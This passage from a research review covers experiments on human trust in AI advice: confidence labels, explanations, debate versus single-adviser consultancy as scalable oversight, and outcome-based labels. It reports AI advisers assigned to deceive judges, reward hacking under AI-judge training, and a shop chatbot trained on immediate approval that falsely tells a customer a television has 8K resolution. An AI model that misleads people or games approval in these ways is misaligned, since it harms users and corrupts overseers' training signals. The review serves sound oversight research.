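Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had always been right. With feedback, people became more sceptical, but most still gave in to the adviser that had always been wrong. Their accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

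Ratings followed the same pattern. With feedback, students rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and the always-right adviser's at 4.1. Without feedback, the ratings were 3.9 and 4.5, a difference that could be due to chance. These students did think the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes, but this didn't affect whom they believed.

The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test because the adviser always argued for the wrong answer on the last question, which was the one each student had most confidently answered correctly. Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong until then talked 48% of students out of the right answer, and one that had always been right talked 38% out of it, which was not a significant difference. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. Feedback therefore made students less likely to be misled by a bad adviser,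 but more likely to be misled by a good one.

A short message that gave an answer without reasons was much less persuasive than a conversation (17% against 42%). When students who received no feedback discussed questions they had been confident about, the adviser persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Short messages were no more persuasive when they were right. In the first two experiments, being right also gave the adviser no advantage on questions students had been unsure about. People seem to need some knowledge of a subject to tell a good argument from a bad one.

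In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Both had to argue for whichever answer they were given. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, while the human advisers persuaded them 65% and 33% of the time. Since each adviser was right about half the time, these rates imply that about 58% of the people who talked to GPT-5 ended up with the right answer, compared with 66% of those who talked to a person. That gap could be due to chance, but people rated GPT-5 as significantly more persuasive, likeable and reliable.

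Ordinary assistants aren't told to defend wrong answers, so such long runs of errors should be rare. The experiments are better evidence of how little people learn from conversation alone than of how often assistants mislead them.

### Confidence labels

If people can't judge answers by their explanations, a chatbot could show a list of sources or a label such as "high confidence". Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such indicators on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half the answers were wrong; one, for example, advised watering a snake plant every day. People rated the answer's accuracy and how much they would trust the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust again.

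On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. Those who saw a confidence indicator gave an average rating of 3.77 when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Correctness and displayed confidence each made a difference of only 0.15 points.

The researchers paired both high and low confidence indicators with right and wrong answers, so the indicators contained no information about correctness and following them couldn't have made people more accurate. The experiment shows that a confidence indicator can shift approval slightly, but not whether an accurate one would help. It also didn't measure readers' accuracy, because nobody had to answer a question or follow the advice.

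Once people knew whether the answer was correct, it no longer mattered which indicator they had seen. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by about 0.5 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 if it was wrong. The same researchers also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what "confidence" means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, but one thought a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so users didn't need to.

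### Explanations that readers can check

Explanations helped much more in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people answered 72.5% of the questions correctly when they saw a model's answer with its explanation, and 48.5% when they saw only the answer. The explanation made them more likely to follow the model when it was right (89.2% against 62.5%) and to find the right answer when the model was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%). These figures imply the model was right on 60% of the questions, so people with explanations outperformed the model. They also rated this form of help most favourably.

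One likely reason is that LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them. A reader can compare each step of the explanation with the question, which isn't possible when the answer depends on an unfamiliar fact. Even so, people left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

Results were weaker on harder problems. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. People judged 53.8% of the answers correctly with no explanation, 58.3% with an argument for the answer, and 60.4% with either the model's full reasoning or arguments for and against the answer.

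The researchers conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't clearly support this, because people who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate. They accepted more right answers, while people who saw the two-sided arguments rejected more wrong ones. With 25 people per group and eight problems each, all these differences could be due to chance. People rated the full reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

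Marking the words a model is unsure about doesn't seem to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), such marks made people agree with the AI more without making them better at finding its errors. AI judges can have the same weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that plausible explanations made most of 14 models more likely to accept answers, with no clear change in how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

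Readers improved most at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, or when they were given explanations of problems they could check themselves. Source passages probably help too, and feedback helps people learn which advisers to doubt. Extra length, an assertive tone, and explanations added to evidence people already had mainly made people more willing to accept answers. Ratings don't reliably show which aids work, because people favoured explanations both on the LSAT, where explanations raised accuracy by 24 points, and in fact-checking, where they made no detectable difference.

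## Do judges decide more accurately after hearing two opposing advisers than after one?

People accepted fewer of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, but also fewer of its right ones, when Si and colleagues showed them arguments for both sides instead of a single explanation. Debate goes further by having two advisers argue for different answers and criticise each other's claims before a judge decides.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one, so that a judge could pick the right answer even if they couldn't find it alone. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. Half of the assigned answers are right, and the judge doesn't know which.

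### One question, with one adviser or two

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues give an example from a science fiction story in which a talking alien ship has captured some humans. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is delivering the humans unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them.

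Suppose a judge who hasn't read the story hears from one adviser, who has read it and must argue for the bounty hunters. The adviser can quote the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and add that bounty hunters usually want their captives unharmed. Software has checked the quotation against the story, so the judge knows it is genuine. The judge can ask where the story mentions bounty hunters, but the adviser can reply with another suggestive quotation.

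In a debate, a second adviser argues for the other answer. This adviser can say that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quote the ship's assurance that its masters only want to "question and examine" the passengers. The judge then sees a passage that the first adviser had good reason to leave out.

Access to the hidden story substitutes for expertise, so an adviser who has read it represents an AI system that knows things its supervisor doesn't. The questions and gold labels come from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues also used.

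These studies measure the judge's accuracy because the judge's decision is meant to become a training label, and the label should favour the right answer. Approval would be useless as a score for debate because the judge must choose one of the two answers, so a model that debates a copy of itself wins half the time, however accurate the judge is.

### Short written arguments

The first experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers. All the workers could look at the story, which was about 5,000 words long. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw the quotations and the arguments.

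On about half the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and was the one careful readers found most tempting. Workers got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The quotations seem to have helped, but adding the arguments did not raise accuracy further. Of 91 workers surveyed, 21 said they had distrusted and ignored the arguments.

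The writers hadn't responded to one another, so the researchers next tested whether rebuttals would help. They hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments and gave 16 judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges who saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, while those who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

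These judges could search the story themselves, so they needed advisers less than someone who can't see it would. The writers also knew that nobody would challenge their final statements, which may have encouraged weak or misleading claims.

### Debaters from a university team

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed both conditions. Their judges saw only the passages of the story that advisers chose to quote. They could question the advisers and continue for as many rounds as they liked, though continuing slightly lowered their score. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers, took turns as advisers and judges. A consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so the limit on what a judge could read in each round was the same with one adviser as with two.

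The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the adviser, with human judges throughout.

| Advisers | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

With human advisers, judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser (p = 0.04), and debates took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0. With GPT-4 as the adviser, the researchers detected no difference.

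One reason is that GPT-4 was worse than humans at misleading judges. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer (74%) than when it argued for the wrong one (87%). Michael and colleagues suggest that catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie gave the judge strong evidence that its answer was wrong, whereas an honest consultant could never fully remove the judge's doubts.

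GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for people. Judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, while people averaged 2.5. An opponent adds little if the other adviser's lies are already obvious or if the opponent can't expose them.

Michael and colleagues also examined about 25 mistaken decisions each from debates and consultancies with human advisers. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the adviser with the right answer had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. Michael and colleagues argue that more skilled advisers would miss less evidence in debates but hide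 it better in consultancies, so judges should become more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy as advisers improve.

The results in the table fit this prediction but are weak evidence for it. GPT-4's accuracy was lower than the human result in debate and higher in consultancy, but neither difference was statistically significant. The main comparison also has two weaknesses. The team collected data from February to August 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over that time. The team calculated the p-value of 0.04 as if every decision were independent, even though the same people and stories appeared repeatedly.

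### GPT-4-Turbo on both sides

Stronger evidence came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. All the advisers were GPT-4-Turbo. On each turn, an adviser wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. In the main test, 21 human judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions.

Judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Judges were significantly more accurate in debates both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions during the exchange (p = 0.048). Being able to ask questions didn't make judges of debates any more accurate.

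People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. This baseline came from a separate set of 24 questions, so the comparison is approximate, but both procedures seem to have helped. With debate, judges were also nearly as accurate as people who had the story, who score at least 89% on questions like these.

The researchers read the transcript of every mistaken decision and recorded what had gone wrong. A decision could have several causes.

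| Cause of the mistake | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from the adviser with the wrong answer | 74% | – |
| Judge trusted that adviser without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Judge misread or overlooked something | 11% | 25% |
| Adviser with the right answer used evidence badly | 13% | 67% |
| Adviser with the right answer didn't respond well to the opponent | – | 26% |

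The pattern is much like the one with human advisers. In consultancies, judges often asked for contrary evidence, but if none appeared, they couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding it or it didn't exist. In debates, the story often contained the evidence an adviser needed, but that adviser failed to quote it.

Verified quotations may account for much of debate's success. In a survey of 16 of the judges during earlier trials, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it was most accurate with only quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. This fits the finding in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment that quotations helped and arguments didn't. Without verified quotations, an adviser defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way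 to find out.

In the same survey, 75% of the judges said debates were easier to judge than consultancies, and debates also made them more accurate.

### When persuasiveness helps the judge

Khan and colleagues' main finding was that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Most of the evidence comes from AI judges.

The researchers created 20 debaters from four language models. Some debaters wrote several arguments and used the most persuasive, and some revised their arguments after criticism. The debaters competed in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The researchers measured persuasiveness by how often the judge chose a debater's side, a form of approval that can be measured without knowing the right answers. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, and the researchers measured how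 often the judge chose the right answer.

They expressed persuasiveness as Elo ratings, which chess players use. These work like the Bradley-Terry scores in a reward model, but on a different scale. Each debater had one rating for defending right answers, E_right, and another for defending wrong ones, E_wrong. When it debates a copy of itself, the predicted accuracy of the judge is

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_wrong − E_right)/400))

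The judge's accuracy stays the same if a debater's ratings for defending right and wrong answers both rise by 100 points. Accuracy rises from 64% to 76% if the debater's rating for right answers goes from 100 to 200 points above its rating for wrong ones. In the tournament, this gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings, so judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters.

In consultancy, the judge hears no rival argument to counter a persuasive adviser. The adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so persuasion lowers the judge's accuracy whenever it increases acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. A perfectly persuasive adviser would reduce accuracy to 50%, because the judge would accept every answer.

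Choosing the most persuasive of several arguments helped wrong answers more than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest this happened because RLHF had already made their models good at defending right answers but rather bad at defending wrong ones, which left more room to improve at the latter.

An opponent can change which arguments are worth making. A lone adviser gains as much from a misleading argument as from an honest one if the judge accepts both. In the story of the alien ship, the claim about bounty hunters is a good choice for a lone adviser, but a bad one if an opponent is about to quote the ship's real purpose. With an opponent, a claim's persuasiveness depends partly on whether the judge still believes it after hearing criticism. This favours true claims only if false ones are easier to criticise and the judge understands the criticism.

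Rebuttal may matter less than seeing the best evidence for both sides. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate after just one or two rounds of debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested the role of rebuttal with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer, but neither consultant sees the other's. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy.

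Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model to win debates, rather than only choosing the best of several arguments. They rewarded the model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, according to how confident an AI judge was in its side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters' reward never depended on which answer was correct. Training a model to win consultancies brought no such improvement, even when the judge read a consultant for each side. This supports the idea that an opponent changes what training rewards, though the gain is modest.

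There is less evidence that people respond to persuasiveness in the same way. Khan and colleagues also had people judge two debaters with lower ratings, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. As expected, judges were less accurate with these debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was very similar with both, even though the debaters' ratings were 139 points apart, so what persuades an AI judge may not persuade a person. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of persuasiveness, because the models and questions differed.

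In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a smaller effect on a wider range of tasks. More persuasive debaters made an AI judge more accurate when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but persuasiveness made less difference when nothing was hidden from the judge.

### Is a consultant like a model trained on approval?

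Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a person who can't fully check an answer must decide whether to approve it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly compares consultancy to everyday use, where someone questions a single model and then decides whether to accept its answer. If the comparison with RLHF holds, approval labels could be wrong in the same ways as judges' decisions in consultancy.

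A model trained on approval can earn more of it by giving better answers. A consultant is assigned an answer and can only argue better, so consultancy leaves out the main way that approval can make a model more accurate. Consultancy most resembles RLHF on questions where the model can't find the right answer, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where most of the story was missing.

Assigning consultants the wrong answer half the time also makes consultancy look worse than advice from a model that is usually right. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers that human consultants defended. Their overall accuracy was 74%, so they must have accepted about 88% of the right ones. If the consultants had been right 90% of the time and judges had responded in the same way, the judges would have been right about 85% of the time, slightly more than the 84% they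 achieved in debates. Accepting every answer would have raised their accuracy to 90%, but they would also have accepted every wrong answer.

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the adviser, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. The researchers reused existing conversations, selecting the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini gave when asked directly. For comparison, they took debates on the same tasks and treated the debater arguing for Gemini's own answer as the one who had chosen. On the tasks with a hidden text, Gemini's own answer was right 88% of the time.

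On those tasks, judges were more accurate overall with a lone adviser than with a debate. But in a debate, they were much more likely to notice when Gemini had chosen a wrong answer, though they did slightly worse when it had chosen the right one. The lone adviser was about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong.

Judges also did worse when Gemini chose a wrong answer itself than when researchers assigned it one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model's own mistakes tend to fall on harder questions. Ordinary consultancy may therefore overstate how often an adviser is wrong but understate how hard its errors are to spot.

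An invented example shows why this matters for training labels. Suppose an adviser is right on 88% of questions.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Adviser with an opponent | 80% | 40% | 78% |

The judge is slightly more accurate with the adviser alone, but only because the adviser is usually right and the judge usually agrees. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, right and wrong answers would get the same reward on average, so the rewards would not train the model to be more accurate. With an opponent, a right answer would get twice the reward of a wrong one. When an adviser is usually right, a judge's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how useful the judge's verdicts are for training.

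Kenton and colleagues instructed models to argue but didn't train them to, so their experiment couldn't detect whether a model trained to be as convincing as possible would choose a wrong answer because it is easier to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later tested AI judges that could see the whole problem. Adding a critic reduced the judges' acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings of models.

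Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among human judges in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four questions each about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a model that they knew was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

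Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly more during the conversation. Someone who copied the model's direct answers would have scored 75%. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who read both arguments were significantly more accurate. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the two arguments didn't respond to each other, so it is only suggestive evidence about how people would judge a full debate.

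## Does debate still help when judges bring their own beliefs?

Judges who had never read the story about the alien ship had no prior opinion about it, but people who rate a model's answers about vaccines or new technology often already have opinions on those subjects. They may reject a good argument because it contradicts their beliefs, or accept a weak one because it supports them.

Two research teams have tested debate on such people. Both asked judges for an answer before the advisers spoke and again afterwards.

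### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that infected people without symptoms may carry as much of the virus as those with symptoms. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work.

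GPT-4o played all the advisers in debates and consultancies. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned verdict. The advisers could cite reliable websites and misinformation, and judges had to rely on what the advisers told them. Each procedure had three rounds and produced 448 final verdicts.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
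| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The 15.2% improvement reported in the abstract for mainstream judges is the gap between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy making them less accurate. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2), as could the difference between the two groups (p = 0.13).

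The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges. Distrust of vaccines apparently has little to do with whether someone knows how long droplets stay in the air, so comparing these groups isn't a very direct test of whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief. Judges' initial confidence provides a better test. Among judges who started with a wrong answer and were at least 70% confident in it, 33% switched to the right answer after a debate and 42% after consultancy. That difference could also be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that debate is better than consultancy at changing a confident person's mind.

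Mainstream judges went from right to wrong less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%). Sceptics did too, but the overall pattern of their changes didn't differ significantly between the two procedures.

Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard a single adviser. After consultancies, judges would have scored better by always saying 50%, which gives a score of 0.25. Mainstream judges who stuck with a wrong answer became about 20 points more confident in it after a consultancy, compared with 10 points after a debate. Judges were overconfident after both procedures, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure.

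The comparison has a serious weakness, because the researchers didn't assign judges to the two procedures at random. All 68 judges did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, and who by then had also had practice. These judges started the debates only slightly more accurate than the full group had started the consultancies, but careful readers may gain more from arguments of any kind. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy may partly reflect who the judges were. The seven-point gain within the debates doesn't depend on that comparison, though less careful judges might gain less.

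### Topics that few people know about

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics on which people tend to have weak beliefs, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, or that they haven't. The judge then chose between two more specific statements. In the aircraft example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable.

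Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers. The adviser on the false side had to argue as if no such aircraft had ever worked reliably, while its opponent could cite Concorde. The researchers collected 507 judgments, and each person judged only one question, so nobody could learn from earlier debates.

In this experiment, people's general beliefs strongly affected their answers. Before the debate, judges with the right general belief chose the right specific statement 62% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the wrong one. After the debate, these rates rose to 70% and 44%, but neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own.

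Among all 92 people who judged debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser, a setup called consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers conclude that debate improves accuracy but consultancy doesn't.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and the consultancy group didn't. If everyone in the debate group had guessed the second time, their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points, more than half of the reported gain. Comparing final accuracy avoids this problem. Debate judges finished 8.9 points ahead, but with groups this small, that gap could easily be due to chance. Their final accuracy of 57.6% wasn't clearly better than guessing either.

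This comparison leaves out two other groups in the experiment who also read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing the question with anyone. With them included, the accuracy of all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. They started close to 50%, so a return to guessing can't explain the improvement, and guessing would produce a final score that high less than 1% of the time. Debate therefore seems to have helped, but by about ten points rather than 16.

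It is harder to say how much better debate was than consultancy. The larger debate group finished ten points ahead, but with only 80 people in the consultancy group, that gap could be due to chance. The two groups may also have put in different amounts of effort, because debate judges in the main group read a finished exchange and earned an average of about £17 an hour, while consultancy judges had to question their adviser and earned about £11.50.

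### Does the benefit carry over to related questions?

People who use a model may face many questions on a topic after reading only one debate about it. To test whether the benefit carries over to other questions, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. For example, someone who had read a debate about American policy in the 1970s might have to say whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight.

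These judges were right 50.6% of the time on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% of the time on the second, after it. The researchers take this to suggest that the benefit transfers, because the final score nearly matches that of people who answered the question they had read about. But the result didn't differ significantly from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests), and the margin of error on the difference between the two groups was about 14 points either way, so debate might help as much with a related question as with the original one, or not at all.

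### Why debate mostly protects right answers

Both experiments recorded how people changed their minds, so their published figures give separate results for judges who started out right and those who started out wrong. The debate figures for science cover all 324 readers.

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
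| Little-known science, debate | 35% | 16% |
| Little-known science, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate did better than consultancy because more of the people who were right at the start stayed right, not because it corrected more mistaken people. In the science experiment, the difference in how many stayed right was too large to attribute to chance, although the overall accuracy results were inconclusive.

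One likely reason is that a debate always includes someone who defends the judge's first answer. A judge who starts out right but hears only an adviser for the wrong answer has no such support. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, half of the judges in that position gave up their right answer. Mainstream judges did so 61% of the time and sceptics 39%.

Debate also protects wrong beliefs, so someone who holds one is better off talking to a single adviser who is right. When judges started out wrong and a lone consultant argued for the correct answer, 75% switched to it. In debates, where a second adviser defended the wrong answer, only 45% did.

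Consultancy again looks worse than it would if the consultant were usually right. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the sessions where the consultant was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. At those rates, consultancy judges would be more accurate than debate judges if the consultant were right more than about 70% of the time.

### Three judges and one vote

Combining several judges' verdicts might cancel out their individual mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this by putting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combining each group's verdicts. They formed the groups after the experiment, so the members never met.

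A simple majority vote was right for 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final score for people in the study. Both increases were significant (p = .028). Weighting by confidence was right for only two more groups than simple voting, so it may not be a real improvement.

These groups also started below 50%, which makes the gain of 19 points look larger. Their final accuracy is roughly what arithmetic predicts. If three people are each right with probability p and make mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are right is

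3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.59, close to the accuracy of individual debate readers, this gives 63%.

Combining verdicts, like combining training labels, doesn't remove a mistake that most people share. After the debate, the weighted vote was right for 86% of groups in which most members had started with the right general belief, and for 44% of groups in which most had started with the wrong one.

Group discussion didn't improve accuracy either. In another part of the experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. In a version where two AI models joined the discussion, people's accuracy rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

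### Debate verdicts as training labels

A label is useful for training if right answers get it more often than wrong ones. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges accepted 84% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a difference of 21 points. In their debates, the right side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, a difference of 40 points. If the errors were random, a model trained on the debate verdicts would get about twice as strong a signal favouring right answers. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the difference was about 17 points for debate and roughly zero for consultancy.

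This makes debate verdicts look clearly better than approval, if approval means accepting what one adviser says. But consultancy, the one-adviser setup, is a good stand-in for training on approval only where the model can't find the right answer.

Errors in debate are also systematic. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 369 people, found that presentation style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether that side was right or wrong. Among the 324 people who read debates about little-known science, being right gave a side an advantage of about the same size. The comparison is only rough because the tasks were different. Still, it suggests that a model trained to win debates could learn style along with accuracy, much as a model trained on approval can.

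Debate labels also take a long time to collect. Each of Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes. A developer could improve the labels by keeping only confident verdicts, but this would mean discarding most of them. In one pool of Carro and colleagues' debate judges, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85. Only 28% of verdicts met that standard.

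None of these experiments trained a model on people's debate verdicts. Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing the idea, but AI models did all the judging, so neither is evidence about human raters.

In the first, from May, Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model write solutions to programming and logic problems and a weaker model judge whether they were right. In the debate version, a critic first gave its verdict on the solution and its reasons. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

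Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points, compared with hearing only the solution's author, in the three pairings of models where the critic had made judges accept fewer wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain. With a stronger judge, the advantage in one of the successful pairings shrank from 14 points to 3, because that judge was already good at marking solutions without a critic. The study tested the quality of the labels, but not what a model would learn from them.

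The second study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), did train a model. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
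|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critic's objections | 74.7% |
| Program checks the final answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's unaided approval and checked answers. The two-point improvement is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it fell when the judge saw only the solution. This stability may matter more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

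People may respond to debates differently than AI judges do. When Carro and colleagues tested AI judges on the same topics, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models knew far more about the topics than the human judges did, so they had less to gain from debate. Debate verdicts are probably better labels than approval when raters can't check an answer themselves, but how much better they would be with human raters is unknown.

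## Can labels be taken from what happens to readers instead of from their approval?

Debate gives people more information before they decide, but the label is still their judgment. A developer could instead wait until someone has acted on a reply, then label the reply by the outcome. Liang and colleagues tried this in their shop experiment, where people rated a chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase suited them.

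Someone who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice affects the guess. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making customers too hopeful. If customers learn the outcome before they rate the advice, false hope should no longer raise the rating.

### Training on simulated purchases

In training, a language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer, and no people took part. The customer was choosing among three products, such as televisions, and had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Each shop's chatbot could see the products' prices and features, though some features were marked as unspecified. The customer couldn't see the features, so it had to ask about them. It talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy, if anything, and then chose the shop with the more satisfying service.

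One version of the chatbot learned from choices the simulated customer made right after the conversations. The other learned from choices made after the customer found out whether the product met the requirement. Each learned from 10,000 preference labels.

The researchers also scored the purchases. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one test, two televisions had 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the more expensive one would have scored 0.77. A third television, at $1,010, had no stated resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate choices told the customer that it had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

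When a 7-billion-parameter chatbot was trained by reinforcement learning on immediate choices, simulated customers' satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their purchases scored −0.71 on average. Training it on choices made with hindsight lowered average satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the average purchase score to 0.18.

### What human shoppers bought

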